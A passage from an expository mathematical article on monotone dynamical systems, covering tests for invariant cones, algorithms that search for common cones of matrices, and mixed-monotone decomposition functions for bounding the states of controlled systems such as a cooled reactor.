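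By contrast, Sontag reports that the same algorithm made a map of yeast gene regulation consistent by removing 43 of 1,082 links, or 4%. Random graphs with the same numbers of nodes, links and negative links needed about 137 removals. He takes this as a sign that natural networks may be close to monotone, which would make them more predictable.

The EGFR result suggests that closeness to monotonicity also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose molecules A and B join to form C at a rate proportional to the product of their amounts. More A or more B produces C faster, but more A also uses up B faster. These effects form a triangle with one negative link, so this ordinary process fails the test for every orthant order. DasGupta and colleagues suggest that changes of variables based on conservation of mass could remove many such triangles. Here the reaction leaves the totals A + C and B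 + C unchanged, and raising either total while holding C fixed never slows the production of C. The model therefore preserves the order that compares A + C, B + C and C, but the cone for this order is not an orthant.

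## Other cones: how to test one and how to find one

The order that compares A + C, B + C and C comes from a cone with three edges. Two edges are the directions "more A" and "more B". The third is the reaction, which removes one unit each of A and B and adds one of C. Because A, B and C all change along that edge, the signs of single derivatives are no longer enough to determine whether the model preserves the order. A more general test can determine this for any cone, but finding a cone is much harder than testing one.

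### The general test

Take two trajectories that start a small step $v$ apart, with $v$ in the cone $K$. The step evolves approximately as $\dot{v} = Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, and the order survives if $v$ never leaves $K$. It could leave only through the boundary. At a boundary point $v$, some nonzero vector $\varphi$ in the dual cone $K^*$ satisfies $\varphi \cdot v = 0$, and $v$ would cross the boundary there if $\varphi \cdot v$ became negative. The test therefore asks that

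$$\varphi \cdot Jv \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } \varphi \in K^*,\; v \in K \text{ and } \varphi \cdot v = 0.$$

Jafarpour and Coogan (2022), in *Monotonicity and Contraction on Polyhedral Cones*, call a matrix with this property K-Metzler, while other authors call it cross-positive. For a smooth model and a cone with non-empty interior, the model is monotone exactly when its Jacobian is K-Metzler at every state and input. With the componentwise order, $\varphi$ and $v$ only need to range over pairs of unit vectors along different axes, and the test becomes the Kamke condition.

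Replacing $J$ by $J + \alpha I$ adds $\alpha\,\varphi \cdot v$, which is zero, so uniform growth or decay does not affect the test. It does matter in a discrete-time model, where the Jacobian must map $K$ into itself, so $\varphi \cdot Jv \ge 0$ must hold for every $\varphi$ in $K^*$ and every $v$ in $K$, whether or not they are perpendicular.

### Cones with flat faces

A computer can run the test if the cone is polyhedral, meaning that it has finitely many flat faces. We can describe such a cone by its faces, as the set of $v$ with $Hv \ge 0$, where each row of $H$ is a vector perpendicular to a face. We can also describe it by its edges, as all non-negative combinations of the columns of a matrix $V$. Jafarpour and Coogan prove that each of these conditions on the Jacobian is equivalent to the K-Metzler property:

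- $H(J + \alpha I)V \ge 0$, entry by entry, for some number $\alpha$.
- $HJ = PH$ for some matrix $P$ whose off-diagonal entries are non-negative.
- $JV = VQ$ for some matrix $Q$ whose off-diagonal entries are non-negative.

For a given Jacobian, each condition is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. The condition with $\alpha$ has only one unknown, but it needs both descriptions of the cone. It is also simple to check by hand. If $h$ is a row of $H$ and $v$ is a column of $V$, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the condition hold for every pair with $h \cdot v > 0$, so we only have to check that $h \cdot Jv \ge 0$ when the edge $v$ lies on the face $h$.

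For the two tanks and the 135-degree wedge $W$, that leaves two checks. The edge $(1, 0)$ lies on the face where the second entry is zero, and $J(1, 0) = (-1, 1)$ has a positive second entry. The edge $(-1, 1)$ lies on the face where the total is zero, and $J(-1, 1) = (2, -2)$ also has total zero. The wedge passes both checks, and we did not have to solve the equations.

The condition with $P$ suits the reaction of A and B. Let the rate be $kab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of A and B. The rows of $H$ are $(1, 0, 1)$, $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, for A + C, B + C and C. The totals never change, so their rows of $P$ are zero. For C,

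$$(kb,\; ka,\; 0) = kb\,(1, 0, 1) + ka\,(0, 1, 1) - (ka + kb)\,(0, 0, 1).$$

At every state with non-negative amounts, only the diagonal coefficient is negative, so the model preserves the order even though its Jacobian changes from state to state.

Converting between a cone's faces and edges can take a lot of computation. One of Jafarpour and Coogan's examples is the cone of vectors whose first entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the others. In 21 dimensions it has 40 edges but $2^{20}$ faces, more than a million. The conditions with $P$ and $Q$ avoid the conversion but introduce a whole matrix of unknowns.

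A nonlinear model has infinitely many Jacobians. *Finding cones for K-cooperative systems* (Kousoulidis and Forni, 2019) covers them with a finite list of matrices $A_1, \dots, A_k$, chosen so that every Jacobian is a non-negative combination of them. If every matrix on the list passes, so does every Jacobian. But the list can be long. If 20 entries of the Jacobian vary independently, each between two limits, the obvious list has one matrix for each combination of limits, or $2^{20}$ matrices.

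### Orders that ignore a common level

Jafarpour and Coogan's tests also work for cones that contain a line, and so does the comparison result.

Their example has four compartments that exchange material. Compartments 1, 2 and 3 are all connected to one another, and 4 is connected only to 3. Each flow is the difference between two levels: $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$, $z_2 = x_2 - x_3$, $z_3 = x_1 - x_3$ and $z_4 = x_3 - x_4$. One state is below another if none of its four flows is larger. Adding the same amount to every level changes no flow, so the cone contains the line through $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. The flows satisfy

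$$\dot{z}_1 = -3z_1, \quad \dot{z}_2 = -3z_2 + z_4, \quad \dot{z}_3 = -3z_3 + z_4, \quad \dot{z}_4 = z_2 + z_3 - 2z_4.$$

No flow has a negative effect on another, so the model preserves the order. This order suits a harm that depends on the flow through a pipe or power line, because one run then covers starting states at every overall level.

In this example, $z_3 = z_1 + z_2$, so we can also write the first equation as $\dot{z}_1 = -2z_1 + z_2 - z_3$, which has a negative link. Jafarpour and Coogan point out that the standard equations for the flows contain such links, which make the monotonicity hard to see. The test requires only that some valid $P$ exist, so one way of writing the equations can fail even if another succeeds.

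### A cooled reactor

Let $x_1$ be the temperature of a reactor above its target and $x_2$ the extra flow of coolant, with time in minutes. A controller raises the flow when the reactor is hot, and the flow lowers the temperature:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - 3x_2, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two links have opposite signs, so no orthant order works. The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 + 3\lambda + 1 = 0$ and are both real, about $-0.38$ and $-2.62$, with eigenvectors $(1, 0.38)$ and $(1, 2.62)$. We can write the difference between two states as $p\,(1, 0.38) + q\,(1, 2.62)$. After time $t$, $p$ is multiplied by $e^{-0.38t}$ and $q$ by $e^{-2.62t}$, so neither changes sign. The model therefore preserves the cone of differences with $p \ge 0$ and $q \ge 0$, whose edges lie along the eigenvectors. In the coordinates $p$ and $q$, this cone is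 the quarter-plane and its order is the componentwise one.

Unfortunately, this cone doesn't help us find the worst start in a box. Suppose the temperature and the flow both start between 0 and 1, and the harm is the temperature. The worst start should be $(1, 0)$, hot and without coolant. But to get there from any other start in the box, we have to raise the temperature, cut the flow, or both. None of those directions lies between $(1, 0.38)$ and $(1, 2.62)$, so in this order $(1, 0)$ is not above any other start in the box.

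A wider cone does better. It keeps the edge $(1, 2.62)$ and replaces the other with $(0, -1)$, the direction "less coolant". The new edge lies on the face where the first entry is zero, and $A(0, -1) = (1, 3)$ has a positive first entry, so it passes. The old edge is an eigenvector, so it stays on its own face and passes too. Every start in the box is now below $(1, 0)$, and moving in any direction in the cone never lowers the temperature. The run from $(1, 0)$ has $x_1(t) \approx 1.17e^{-0.38t} - 0.17e^{-2.62t}$, which is about 0.545 after two minutes, so no run that starts in the box can be hotter than that at two minutes.

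### Rotation with growth

The next model rotates in two variables and grows in a third:

$$\dot{x} = -y, \qquad \dot{y} = x, \qquad \dot{z} = 0.5z.$$

The links between $x$ and $y$ have opposite signs, which again rules out every orthant order. But the difference between two trajectories obeys the model's equations, so its horizontal length $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ stays constant while its height $z$ grows. If the height is at least the horizontal length at the start, it stays that way, so the model preserves the round cone $z \ge \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$.

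The K-Metzler test confirms this. Up to scale, a boundary vector is $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 1)$, and the dual vector perpendicular to it is $\varphi = (-\cos\theta, -\sin\theta, 1)$. Then $Jv = (-\sin\theta, \cos\theta, 0.5)$. The horizontal terms of $\varphi \cdot Jv$ cancel and leave 0.5, which is positive.

Software that needs flat faces might replace the round cone by a pyramid over a regular polygon with $N$ sides. Scale the polygon so that at height $z$ each side is at distance $z$ from the axis. Let $n$ be the outward horizontal direction at one side and $t$ the direction a quarter-turn further on. Points on that face have horizontal position $zn + st$, where $s$ runs from $-z\tan(\pi/N)$ to $z\tan(\pi/N)$. The rotation moves such a point with horizontal velocity $zt - sn$. The quantity $z - n \cdot (x, y)$, which is zero on the face and positive inside, therefore changes at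 the rate

$$0.5z + s.$$

At the corner where $s = -z\tan(\pi/N)$, this is non-negative only if $\tan(\pi/N) \le 0.5$. The pyramid therefore needs at least seven sides, since $\tan(\pi/6) \approx 0.577$ is too large and $\tan(\pi/7) \approx 0.482$ is small enough.

If $z$ grows more slowly, the pyramid needs more sides: 63 at a growth rate of 0.05 and 315 at a rate of 0.01. If $z$ does not grow at all, the model still preserves the round cone but no pyramid of this kind.

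Even the round cone cannot bound every harm. It works for $z$ and $z + x$ but not for $x$ alone, and no other cone with non-empty interior works for $x$ either. After half a turn, the difference in $x$ between two trajectories changes sign. If $x$ never decreased in any direction in the cone, then $-x$ could never decrease either, so every direction in the cone would leave $x$ unchanged, which is impossible if the cone has non-empty interior.

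### Conservation laws and reaction coordinates

The reactions in a chemical network can help you find a cone. The usual model is $\dot{x} = \Gamma v(x)$, where $x$ lists the amounts of the substances and $v$ the rates of the reactions. Column $j$ of $\Gamma$, the reaction vector of reaction $j$, lists how much of each substance that reaction makes or uses up. A trajectory can move only along combinations of these vectors, so any total that no reaction changes is conserved.

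Instead of the amounts, we can keep track of how far each reaction has run. These reaction coordinates $\xi$ satisfy $x = x(0) + \Gamma\xi$ and $\dot{\xi} = v(x)$. The influence of reaction $k$ on the rate of reaction $j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial \xi_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_i}\,\Gamma_{ik}.$$

The model is monotone in the reaction coordinates if two conditions hold. First, a reaction never slows down when there is more of a substance it uses, and never speeds up when there is more of a substance it makes. Second, we can choose a forward direction for every reaction so that no two reactions both make the same substance or both use it. Then if reaction $j$ uses substance $i$, any other reaction that involves $i$ makes it, and so never slows reaction $j$. If reaction $j$ makes $i$, any other reaction that involves $i$ uses it, and again never slows reaction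 $j$. Every term of the sum is therefore non-negative.

Banaji (2010), in *Cycle structure in SR and DSR graphs*, states a result of this kind for the amounts themselves. If the reaction vectors are also linearly independent, the model preserves a cone whose edges are the reaction vectors, among states with the same conserved totals. One of his examples has five substances and three reversible reactions:

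$$A_1 + A_2 \rightleftharpoons B_1, \qquad A_2 + A_3 \rightleftharpoons B_2, \qquad A_3 \rightleftharpoons 2A_1.$$

If the first and last reactions are read from left to right and the middle one from right to left, the first uses $A_1$ and $A_2$, the middle one makes $A_2$ and $A_3$, and the last uses $A_3$ and makes $A_1$. Each substance is made by one reaction and used by another, so there is no conflict and the cone works, although the reaction of $A_1$ with $A_2$ already rules out every orthant order.

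The restriction to equal totals makes a safety bound less useful. The reactions conserve $A_1 + 2A_3 + B_1 + 2B_2$ and $A_2 + B_1 + B_2$, so a bounding state covers only starting states that match it in both totals. An operator who is unsure how much material is in the vessel therefore needs either many runs or a larger cone. The cone for A + C, B + C and C has no such restriction, because its edges "more A" and "more B" connect states with different totals.

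Some networks preserve a cone that no change of coordinates can turn into an orthant. Banaji's example combines $A + B \rightleftharpoons C$ with $A \rightleftharpoons B$. The first reaction uses A and B together and the second converts one into the other, so whichever direction we write each reaction in, both use, or both make, one of the two substances. The network still preserves a cone with more edges than the space has dimensions. Banaji says it is unclear how common such networks are.

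### When a single matrix has a cone

The eigenvalues of a linear model determine whether it preserves any cone. In discrete time, the model is $x(k+1) = Ax(k)$. After many steps, the fastest-growing part of $x(k)$ dominates its direction. If that part keeps rotating or flipping, $x(k)$ eventually points almost opposite to an earlier direction, and a closed cone containing the whole sequence would contain a line.

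The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. As Brundu and Zennaro (2018), in *Cones and matrix invariance*, recount, a matrix that maps a proper cone into itself must have its spectral radius as an eigenvalue, with an eigenvector in the cone. This alone does not guarantee a cone. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

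Its spectral radius is 1, and 1 is an eigenvalue. But after $k$ steps, the lower block sends $(0, 0, 1)$ to a vector whose middle entry has size $k$ and alternates in sign with each step. So almost every starting vector eventually alternates between directions close to $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, -1, 0)$.

Vandergraft found the necessary and sufficient condition in 1968. The spectral radius must be an eigenvalue, and no other eigenvalue of the same absolute value may have a larger Jordan block. A Jordan block of size $m$ multiplies the usual exponential growth by a factor of order $k^{m-1}$ after $k$ steps. The example fails this condition because $-1$ has a block of size 2 and $1$ has only blocks of size 1.

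In continuous time, real parts replace absolute values, because an eigenvalue $\lambda$ contributes a factor $e^{\lambda t}$, whose size depends only on the real part of $\lambda$. The condition is then that some real eigenvalue is at least as large as the real part of every other eigenvalue, and that no eigenvalue with the same real part has a larger Jordan block. A cone therefore exists whenever all the eigenvalues are real, as in the reactor.

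Pure rotation in the plane preserves no cone. Its eigenvalues, $i$ and $-i$, are not real. Half a turn also takes every vector $v$ to $-v$, so a preserved cone would have to contain both, which the cone of a partial order cannot do for nonzero $v$. Damping all directions equally does not help, because it only rescales vectors, and a cone already contains every positive multiple of its members. If the coolant flow in the reactor decayed at a rate $d$ instead of 3, the eigenvalues would be real only for $d \ge 2$. For $d < 2$, the temperature overshoots its target and spirals in, and no cone is preserved.

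A model strictly preserves a cone if it moves every nonzero vector on the boundary into the interior. Brundu and Zennaro restate Vandergraft's theorem for this case. In discrete time, a matrix strictly preserves some proper cone exactly when it has a simple positive eigenvalue (a single root of the characteristic equation) that exceeds every other eigenvalue in absolute value. In continuous time, one simple real eigenvalue must exceed the real parts of all the others. We can then build a cone by splitting each vector into a multiple $z$ of the leading eigenvector and a remainder $w$. With a suitable measure of length, $w$ grows more slowly than $z$, so the model strictly preserves the cone where the length of $w$ is at most $z$. The round cone above is an example.

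### One cone for every Jacobian

Nonlinear models are harder. As with lists of signs, a single cone has to work at every state, and Jacobians that each have a cone of their own may share none. Take

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have eigenvalues 1 and 0, so each has a cone. Suppose they shared one with non-empty interior. Applying $A_1$ to a suitable vector in this cone gives a positive multiple of $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$. $A_2$ maps $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, -1)$, which $A_1$ then maps to $(-1, 0)$. The same two steps take $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, so the cone would contain a line. The same argument works in continuous time, because a long enough run under either matrix brings directions arbitrarily close to those the matrix produces.

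No algorithm can decide in every case whether a finite set of matrices shares an invariant cone. Protasov proved this in 2010 for sets of four integer matrices, according to *Constructive solution of the common invariant cone problem* (Mejstrik and Protasov, 2025). He also proved that the problem is NP-hard when the entries of the four matrices take at most four values. Both results concern models that move in steps, where each matrix must map the cone into itself. The matrices in the undecidability proof also share an invariant subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that every matrix maps into itself. Mejstrik and Protasov call sets without such a subspace irreducible. They believe the problem is undecidable for these sets too, but nobody has proved it.

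It is still sometimes possible to prove that no common cone exists. If several matrices preserve a cone, so does every product of them, so every product must have its spectral radius as an eigenvalue. In the example, $A_1A_2$ has eigenvalues $-1$ and 0, so the matrices share no cone. *Perron matrix semigroups* (Protasov, 2025) shows that, with rare exceptions, an irreducible set of matrices does share a cone if every product passes this test. The rotations of three-dimensional space are one exception. Each rotation fixes an axis, so it has its spectral radius, 1, as an eigenvalue, but the rotations share no cone because together they can turn any direction into its opposite. Since there are infinitely many products, checking them one by one can rule out a common cone but cannot prove that one exists.

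### Growing a cone from its rays

Kousoulidis and Forni search for a polyhedral cone that a continuous-time model strictly preserves. They do this to prove convergence, because almost all trajectories of such a model settle at fixed points if all of them are bounded. The comparison result doesn't need strictness, and requiring it excludes any model whose trajectories typically settle into a repeating cycle.

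They begin with two quick checks on the matrices $A_1, \dots, A_k$. First, each matrix needs a simple real eigenvalue larger than the real parts of all its other eigenvalues. Let $r_i$ be the eigenvector of $A_i$ for that eigenvalue, and $h_i$ that of its transpose. The model pulls directions towards $r_i$, which must lie in the interior of any common cone, and $h_i$ must lie in the interior of the dual cone. The second check is therefore that every product $h_j \cdot r_i$ is positive with the right choice of signs for the eigenvectors. To choose them, one fixes the sign of $h_1$, picks the sign of each $r_i$ so that $h_1 \cdot r_i > 0$, picks the sign of each remaining $h_j$ so that $h_j \cdot r_j > 0$, and then checks that the other products are positive.

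In the example with no common cone, $r_1 = h_1 = (1, 0)$, $r_2 = (1, 1)$ and $h_2 = (-1, 2)$. These signs already follow the rule, but $h_2 \cdot r_1 = -1, so no cone exists. The checks take little compute, so they can be run on Jacobians from randomly sampled states before anyone compiles a list that covers them all. A single failure rules out a strictly preserved cone, but passing on every sample doesn't prove that one exists.

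If the matrices pass, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Build an inner cone with the vectors $r_i$ as its rays and an outer cone with the vectors $h_i$ as the normals of its faces. Any solution must lie between them.
2. Start with the inner cone and add small random vectors until the cone surrounds it, while staying inside the outer cone.
3. Move every ray a short time forward under each $A_i$, and push the result slightly away from $r_i$. Add these new rays to the cone.
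4. Discard rays that are combinations of others, and use linear programmes to test whether the model strictly preserves the cone. If it does, stop.
5. Otherwise repeat from step 3, but give up if the cone reaches the edge of the outer cone or the number of rounds exceeds a limit.

Step 3 makes room in the cone for the places its rays are about to go. The push makes the cone slightly too wide, which is how the algorithm can reach a strictly preserved cone instead of one that the model only just preserves. In step-by-step form, the operation on each ray is

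$$W_i = I + \tau_i(A_i - \lambda_i I) - w_i\, r_i h_i^{\mathsf{T}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the leading eigenvalue, $\tau_i$ the length of the time step and $w_i$ the strength of the push. For a single matrix, suitable settings make the basic version without the push converge. For several matrices Kousoulidis and Forni give no guarantee, so when the search gives up, a cone may still exist.

They tried it on a network of agents that move towards agreement with their neighbours, but with two links that could be repulsive. The algorithm found a cone with 52 rays that works for both links at once as long as their slopes stay between $-0.9$ and 1. Giving the agents inertia doubled the number of variables and led to cones with far more rays. The search took 10 hours and found 11,738 rays at a time constant of 0.3, and took 20 minutes and found 4,278 at 0.1. For time constants of 1 or more, the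 quick checks ruled out every strictly preserved cone.

Kousoulidis and Forni attribute the large ray counts to a small gap between the leading eigenvalue and the complex ones. The pyramids show the same effect. When growth in $z$ is slow, a direction has little time to move inward before the rotation carries it across a face. Inertia tends to produce complex eigenvalues, so models of moving machinery are likely to need many rays.

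### Proving that no cone exists

Mejstrik and Protasov work with finite, irreducible sets of matrices for discrete-time models. They first explain why the most natural method for finding a common cone fails. The method starts with the leading eigenvector of the matrices' average, adds its images under every matrix, then the images of those, and stops when nothing new appears. If a common cone exists, the growing cone approaches the smallest one from inside. When every matrix is invertible, it never reaches that cone, so the method never stops, even for matrices with only positive entries, which preserve the positive orthant.

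Their Primal-Dual Algorithm tests for a common cone by growing one set of vectors from the matrices and another from their transposes. If a common cone exists, the first set lies in it and the second lies in its dual, so no inner product between the sets can be negative. One negative product therefore proves that no common cone exists. Mejstrik and Protasov show that the algorithm stops if no common cone exists and runs forever if one does.

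A separate procedure, the Polyhedral Cone Algorithm, constructs a cone. It also adds images of vectors, but stretches each one away from a central axis by a factor $t$ slightly greater than 1, so that the growing cone can overshoot the smallest invariant cone. If the procedure returns a cone, every matrix provably maps that cone into itself. If it reports failure, either this value of $t$ was too large or no cone exists. It may also run forever without an answer. Because the procedure doesn't always settle whether a cone exists, the pair of algorithms does not contradict the undecidability result, which may not apply to irreducible sets anyway.

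Mejstrik and Protasov tested the algorithms on pairs of random matrices with normally distributed entries, keeping only pairs in which each matrix had its spectral radius as an eigenvalue.

| Dimension | Pairs tested | Proved to have no cone | Cone constructed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 114 | 37 | 77 | 0 |
| 3 | 243 | 156 | 87 | 0 |
| 4 | 352 | 276 | 70 | 6 |
| 5 | 331 | 284 | 42 | 5 |
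| 8 | 456 | 421 | not reported | 35 |
| 12 | 450 | 418 | not reported | 32 |
| 17 | 450 | 436 | not reported | 14 |

Up to dimension 5, the algorithms either constructed a cone or proved that none exists for at least 98% of the pairs. From dimension 6 the constructive part usually took too long, so the figures for 8, 12 and 17 come from the Primal-Dual Algorithm alone, and its high success rate there counts only proofs that no cone exists. The share of pairs with a constructed cone had already dropped from 68% in dimension 2 to 13% in dimension 5. Random matrices are a poor guide to models of physical processes, which have far more structure, but this software is unlikely to find a cone for a model with a dozen variables.

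The constructed cones can also have thousands of edges. In another experiment, Mejstrik and Protasov took pairs of random matrices with entries between 0 and 1 and subtracted the largest multiple of the identity for which a common cone still existed. The cones they constructed near this limit averaged about 3,200 edges in dimension 3 and 14,400 in dimension 7.

Others are simple enough to check by hand. Mejstrik and Protasov give the pair

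$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entry $-1$ in $A_2$ rules out every orthant order. But both matrices preserve the cone with edges $(1, 1, 1)$, $(1, 1, 0)$, $(-1, 2, 1)$ and $(-1, 1, 1)$. Of the eight images of these edges, six are multiples of an edge. The other two are sums of edges with positive coefficients, since $A_2(-1, 2, 1) = (1, 3, 2) = (1, 1, 1) + (1, 1, 0) + (-1, 1, 1)$ and $A_2(-1, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 1) = \tfrac{2}{3}(1, 1, 1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1, 1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 1)$. This is another cone that no change of coordinates turns into an orthant, because it has four edges and an orthant in three dimensions has three.

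### Choosing a controller to fit the cone

Designers who can still change the controller may not have to search for a cone. Jafarpour and Coogan start from a safe region with flat sides that lies between a lowest and a highest corner, take the faces of the cone from those sides, and then look for a feedback rule $u = Fx$ that makes the controlled model monotone for this cone. The condition $H(A_i + BF + \alpha I)V \ge 0$, where $B$ describes how the control acts on the state, is linear in the unknowns $F$ and $\alpha$, so designers can search for both with a single linear programme.

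The programme also requires the state to move down in the order from the highest corner and up from the lowest, even under the worst disturbance within known limits. If the programme has a solution, no trajectory that starts in the region can leave it, because monotonicity keeps every trajectory between the two that start at those corners. Otherwise, the designers have to try another region or another form of controller.

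### Room for error in the model

A strictly preserved cone also works for slightly different models. Consider all pairs of unit vectors $\varphi$ in $K^*$ and $v$ in $K$ with $\varphi \cdot v = 0$. If the model strictly preserves $K$, then $\varphi \cdot Jv$ is positive for every pair, and since the pairs form a closed and bounded set, it has a smallest value $m > 0$. Now let the true Jacobian be $J + E$, where the error $E$ stretches no unit vector to a length greater than $m$. Then

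$$\varphi \cdot (J + E)v \ge m - m = 0,$$

so the true model preserves the order too. For the round cone, the vectors $\varphi$ and $v$ used above each have length $\sqrt{2}$, so $m = 0.5/2 = 0.25$.

A cone with an eigenvector as an edge has no such margin. In the reactor, the wider cone with edges $(0, -1)$ and $(1, 2.62)$ works if the coolant flow decays at a rate of 3, but fails if the true rate is 2.9. Replace the edge $(1, 2.62)$ by $(1, s)$ and let the decay rate be $d$. The new edge lies on the face $sv_1 - v_2 = 0$, and the test there requires

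$$-s^2 + sd - 1 \ge 0, \quad \text{or} \quad d \ge s + \frac{1}{s}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s = 1$, where it equals 2. The cone with edges $(0, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ therefore works for every decay rate of at least 2, even if the rate varies with the state. No cone works for a lower rate. At $d = 3$, this cone's margin is $m = 0.5$. Its wedge is narrower, 135 degrees instead of about 159, so a bounding state generally covers fewer starts, but in this example every start in the box is still below $(1, 0)$.

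Kousoulidis and Forni observed a similar tolerance in a model of a spring driven by an electric motor. They found a cone for spring slopes between $-2$ and 5, a range that includes springs with two stable resting positions. When they increased the damping, the same cone worked for slopes between $-2.6$ and 6.1, and they only had to rerun the linear programmes.

This tolerance applies to the order but not to the numbers in the bound. If the reactor has an unknown source of heat, its Jacobian does not change and it still preserves the order, but the simulated run from $(1, 0)$ is too cool. We can correct the bound by adding to the simulated rate of change a vector at least as high in the order as any possible error. If the unknown source adds at most 0.1 to $\dot{x}_1$, we add $(0.1, 0)$. The new run settles 0.3 above the target temperature instead of at the target, and at every moment it is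 at least as hot as the real reactor started anywhere in the box.

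## Upper and lower bounds when no useful order is preserved

Some models preserve no cone, such as the reactor when its coolant flow decays too slowly, and others may preserve one that nobody can find. Simulating two copies of such a model together still gives upper and lower bounds in a single run. Wherever one variable influences another negatively, each copy uses the other copy's value of the influencing variable.

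### Two copies of one model

In the reactor, coolant lowers the temperature. An upper bound on the temperature should therefore assume the least coolant, and a lower bound the most. Let $\underline{x}$ be the lower copy and $\overline{x}$ the upper one. Then

$$\dot{\overline{x}}_1 = -\underline{x}_2, \quad \dot{\overline{x}}_2 = \overline{x}_1 - 3\overline{x}_2, \qquad \dot{\underline{x}}_1 = -\overline{x}_2, \quad \dot{\underline{x}}_2 = \underline{x}_1 - 3\underline{x}_2.$$

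For a general model $\dot{x} = F(x)$, the recipe is a decomposition function $d(x, \hat{x})$. Abate, Dutreix and Coogan (2020), in *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances*, define it by three conditions:

- $d(x, x) = F(x)$.
- $d_i$ never falls when $x_j$ rises, for $j \ne i$.
- $d_i$ never rises when any $\hat{x}_j$ rises, including $\hat{x}_i$.

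A model with such a function is called mixed-monotone. The two copies form a doubled model, known as the embedding system:

$$\dot{\underline{x}} = d(\underline{x}, \overline{x}), \qquad \dot{\overline{x}} = d(\overline{x}, \underline{x}).$$

In the doubled model, links within a copy are positive and links between copies are negative, so the model passes the sign test for the order in which $(a, b)$ is below $(a', b')$ when $a \le a'$ and $b' \le b$ componentwise.

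If both copies start at the same state $x$, they stay together and follow the true trajectory, because $d(x, x) = F(x)$. If they start instead at the lowest corner $a$ and the highest corner $b$ of a box that contains $x$, then $a \le x \le b$, so the pair $(a, b)$ starts below $(x, x)$ in the doubled order and stays below it. Hence $\underline{x}(t) \le x(t) \le \overline{x}(t)$ at all later times, and the two copies bound every trajectory of the original model that starts in the box. The largest value of a harm over the box between $\underline{x}(t)$ and $\overline{x}(t)$ is then an upper bound on that harm at time $t$.

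If outside disturbances lie between known limits, $d$ also takes the disturbances as arguments, and the lower copy receives the least favourable values for a lower bound. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters for complex control systems, presents the method as an efficient way to bound the states a system can reach, because it takes one simulation with twice as many variables.

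The embedding comes from population biology. Enciso, Smith and Sontag (2005), in *Non-monotone systems decomposable into monotone systems with negative feedback*, credit it to Gouzé and Cosner, who both applied it to Lotka–Volterra models of interacting species. Abate and colleagues point to a similar approach in a 1976 paper by Smale on competing species. Coogan and Arcak later brought the embedding to control engineering, where they used it in 2015 to build finite versions of continuous models and in 2016 to study traffic networks.

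### The linear case

For $\dot{x} = Ax$, write $A = M - N$. Here $N$ holds the sizes of the negative off-diagonal entries and $M$ holds everything else, including the whole diagonal. Then $d(x, \hat{x}) = Mx - N\hat{x}$ is a decomposition function, and

$$\dot{\underline{x}} = M\underline{x} - N\overline{x}, \qquad \dot{\overline{x}} = M\overline{x} - N\underline{x}.$$

Adding and subtracting these equations gives the centre $c = (\underline{x} + \overline{x})/2$ and the widths $\delta = \overline{x} - \underline{x}$:

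$$\dot{c} = (M - N)c = Ac, \qquad \dot{\delta} = (M + N)\delta.$$

The centre of the box follows the model exactly, while the widths follow a different model in which every negative link is made positive.

If some orthant order works, this costs nothing. For the two strains of algae, the upper copy of the toxic strain and the lower copy of the harmless one satisfy

$$\dot{\overline{x}}_1 = -2\overline{x}_1 - \underline{x}_2, \qquad \dot{\underline{x}}_2 = -\overline{x}_1 - 2\underline{x}_2,$$

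which are the original equations, started from $(1, 0)$. The other two values follow the original equations from $(0, 1)$. The doubled model therefore finds the two correct corners without anyone choosing an order. When a loop has an odd number of negative links, the copies do not separate in this way, and the box can become too large.

### Which models have a decomposition function

Abate and colleagues prove that every model has one if its rates of change are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the rates at two states never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Their construction looks at the faces of the box. Without disturbances, it is

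$$d_i(\underline{x}, \overline{x}) = \min_{y} F_i(y), \qquad d_i(\overline{x}, \underline{x}) = \max_{y} F_i(y),$$

where $y$ ranges over the states of the box with $y_i = \underline{x}_i$ in the minimum and $y_i = \overline{x}_i$ in the maximum. Each face moves just fast enough to keep ahead of the fastest state on it.

Upper and lower bounds can also handle influences that change sign. One example is $\dot{x}_1 = |x_1 - x_2|$, $\dot{x}_2 = -x_1$, where $x_2$ suppresses $x_1$ when $x_2 < x_1$ and promotes it when $x_2 > x_1$. The rate of change of the lower copy, $\underline{x}_1$, is the smallest distance from $\underline{x}_1$ to any value between $\underline{x}_2$ and $\overline{x}_2$, which is zero if $\underline{x}_1$ lies between them. The rate of change of the upper copy, $\overline{x}_1$, is the largest distance from $\overline{x}_1$ to any value in that interval.

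This decomposition function is called tight because its box always lies inside the box from any other decomposition function. For linear models it is the function $Mx - N\hat{x}$ above. But computing it requires solving an optimization problem for each face of the box at every moment. Sometimes there is a formula, but its number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The method then loses its appeal, which is that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

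A cheaper construction uses limits on the derivatives. If $\partial F_i/\partial x_j \ge -m_{ij}$ everywhere, with $m_{ij} \ge 0$, then

$$d_i(x, \hat{x}) = F_i(x) + \sum_{j \ne i} m_{ij}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)$$

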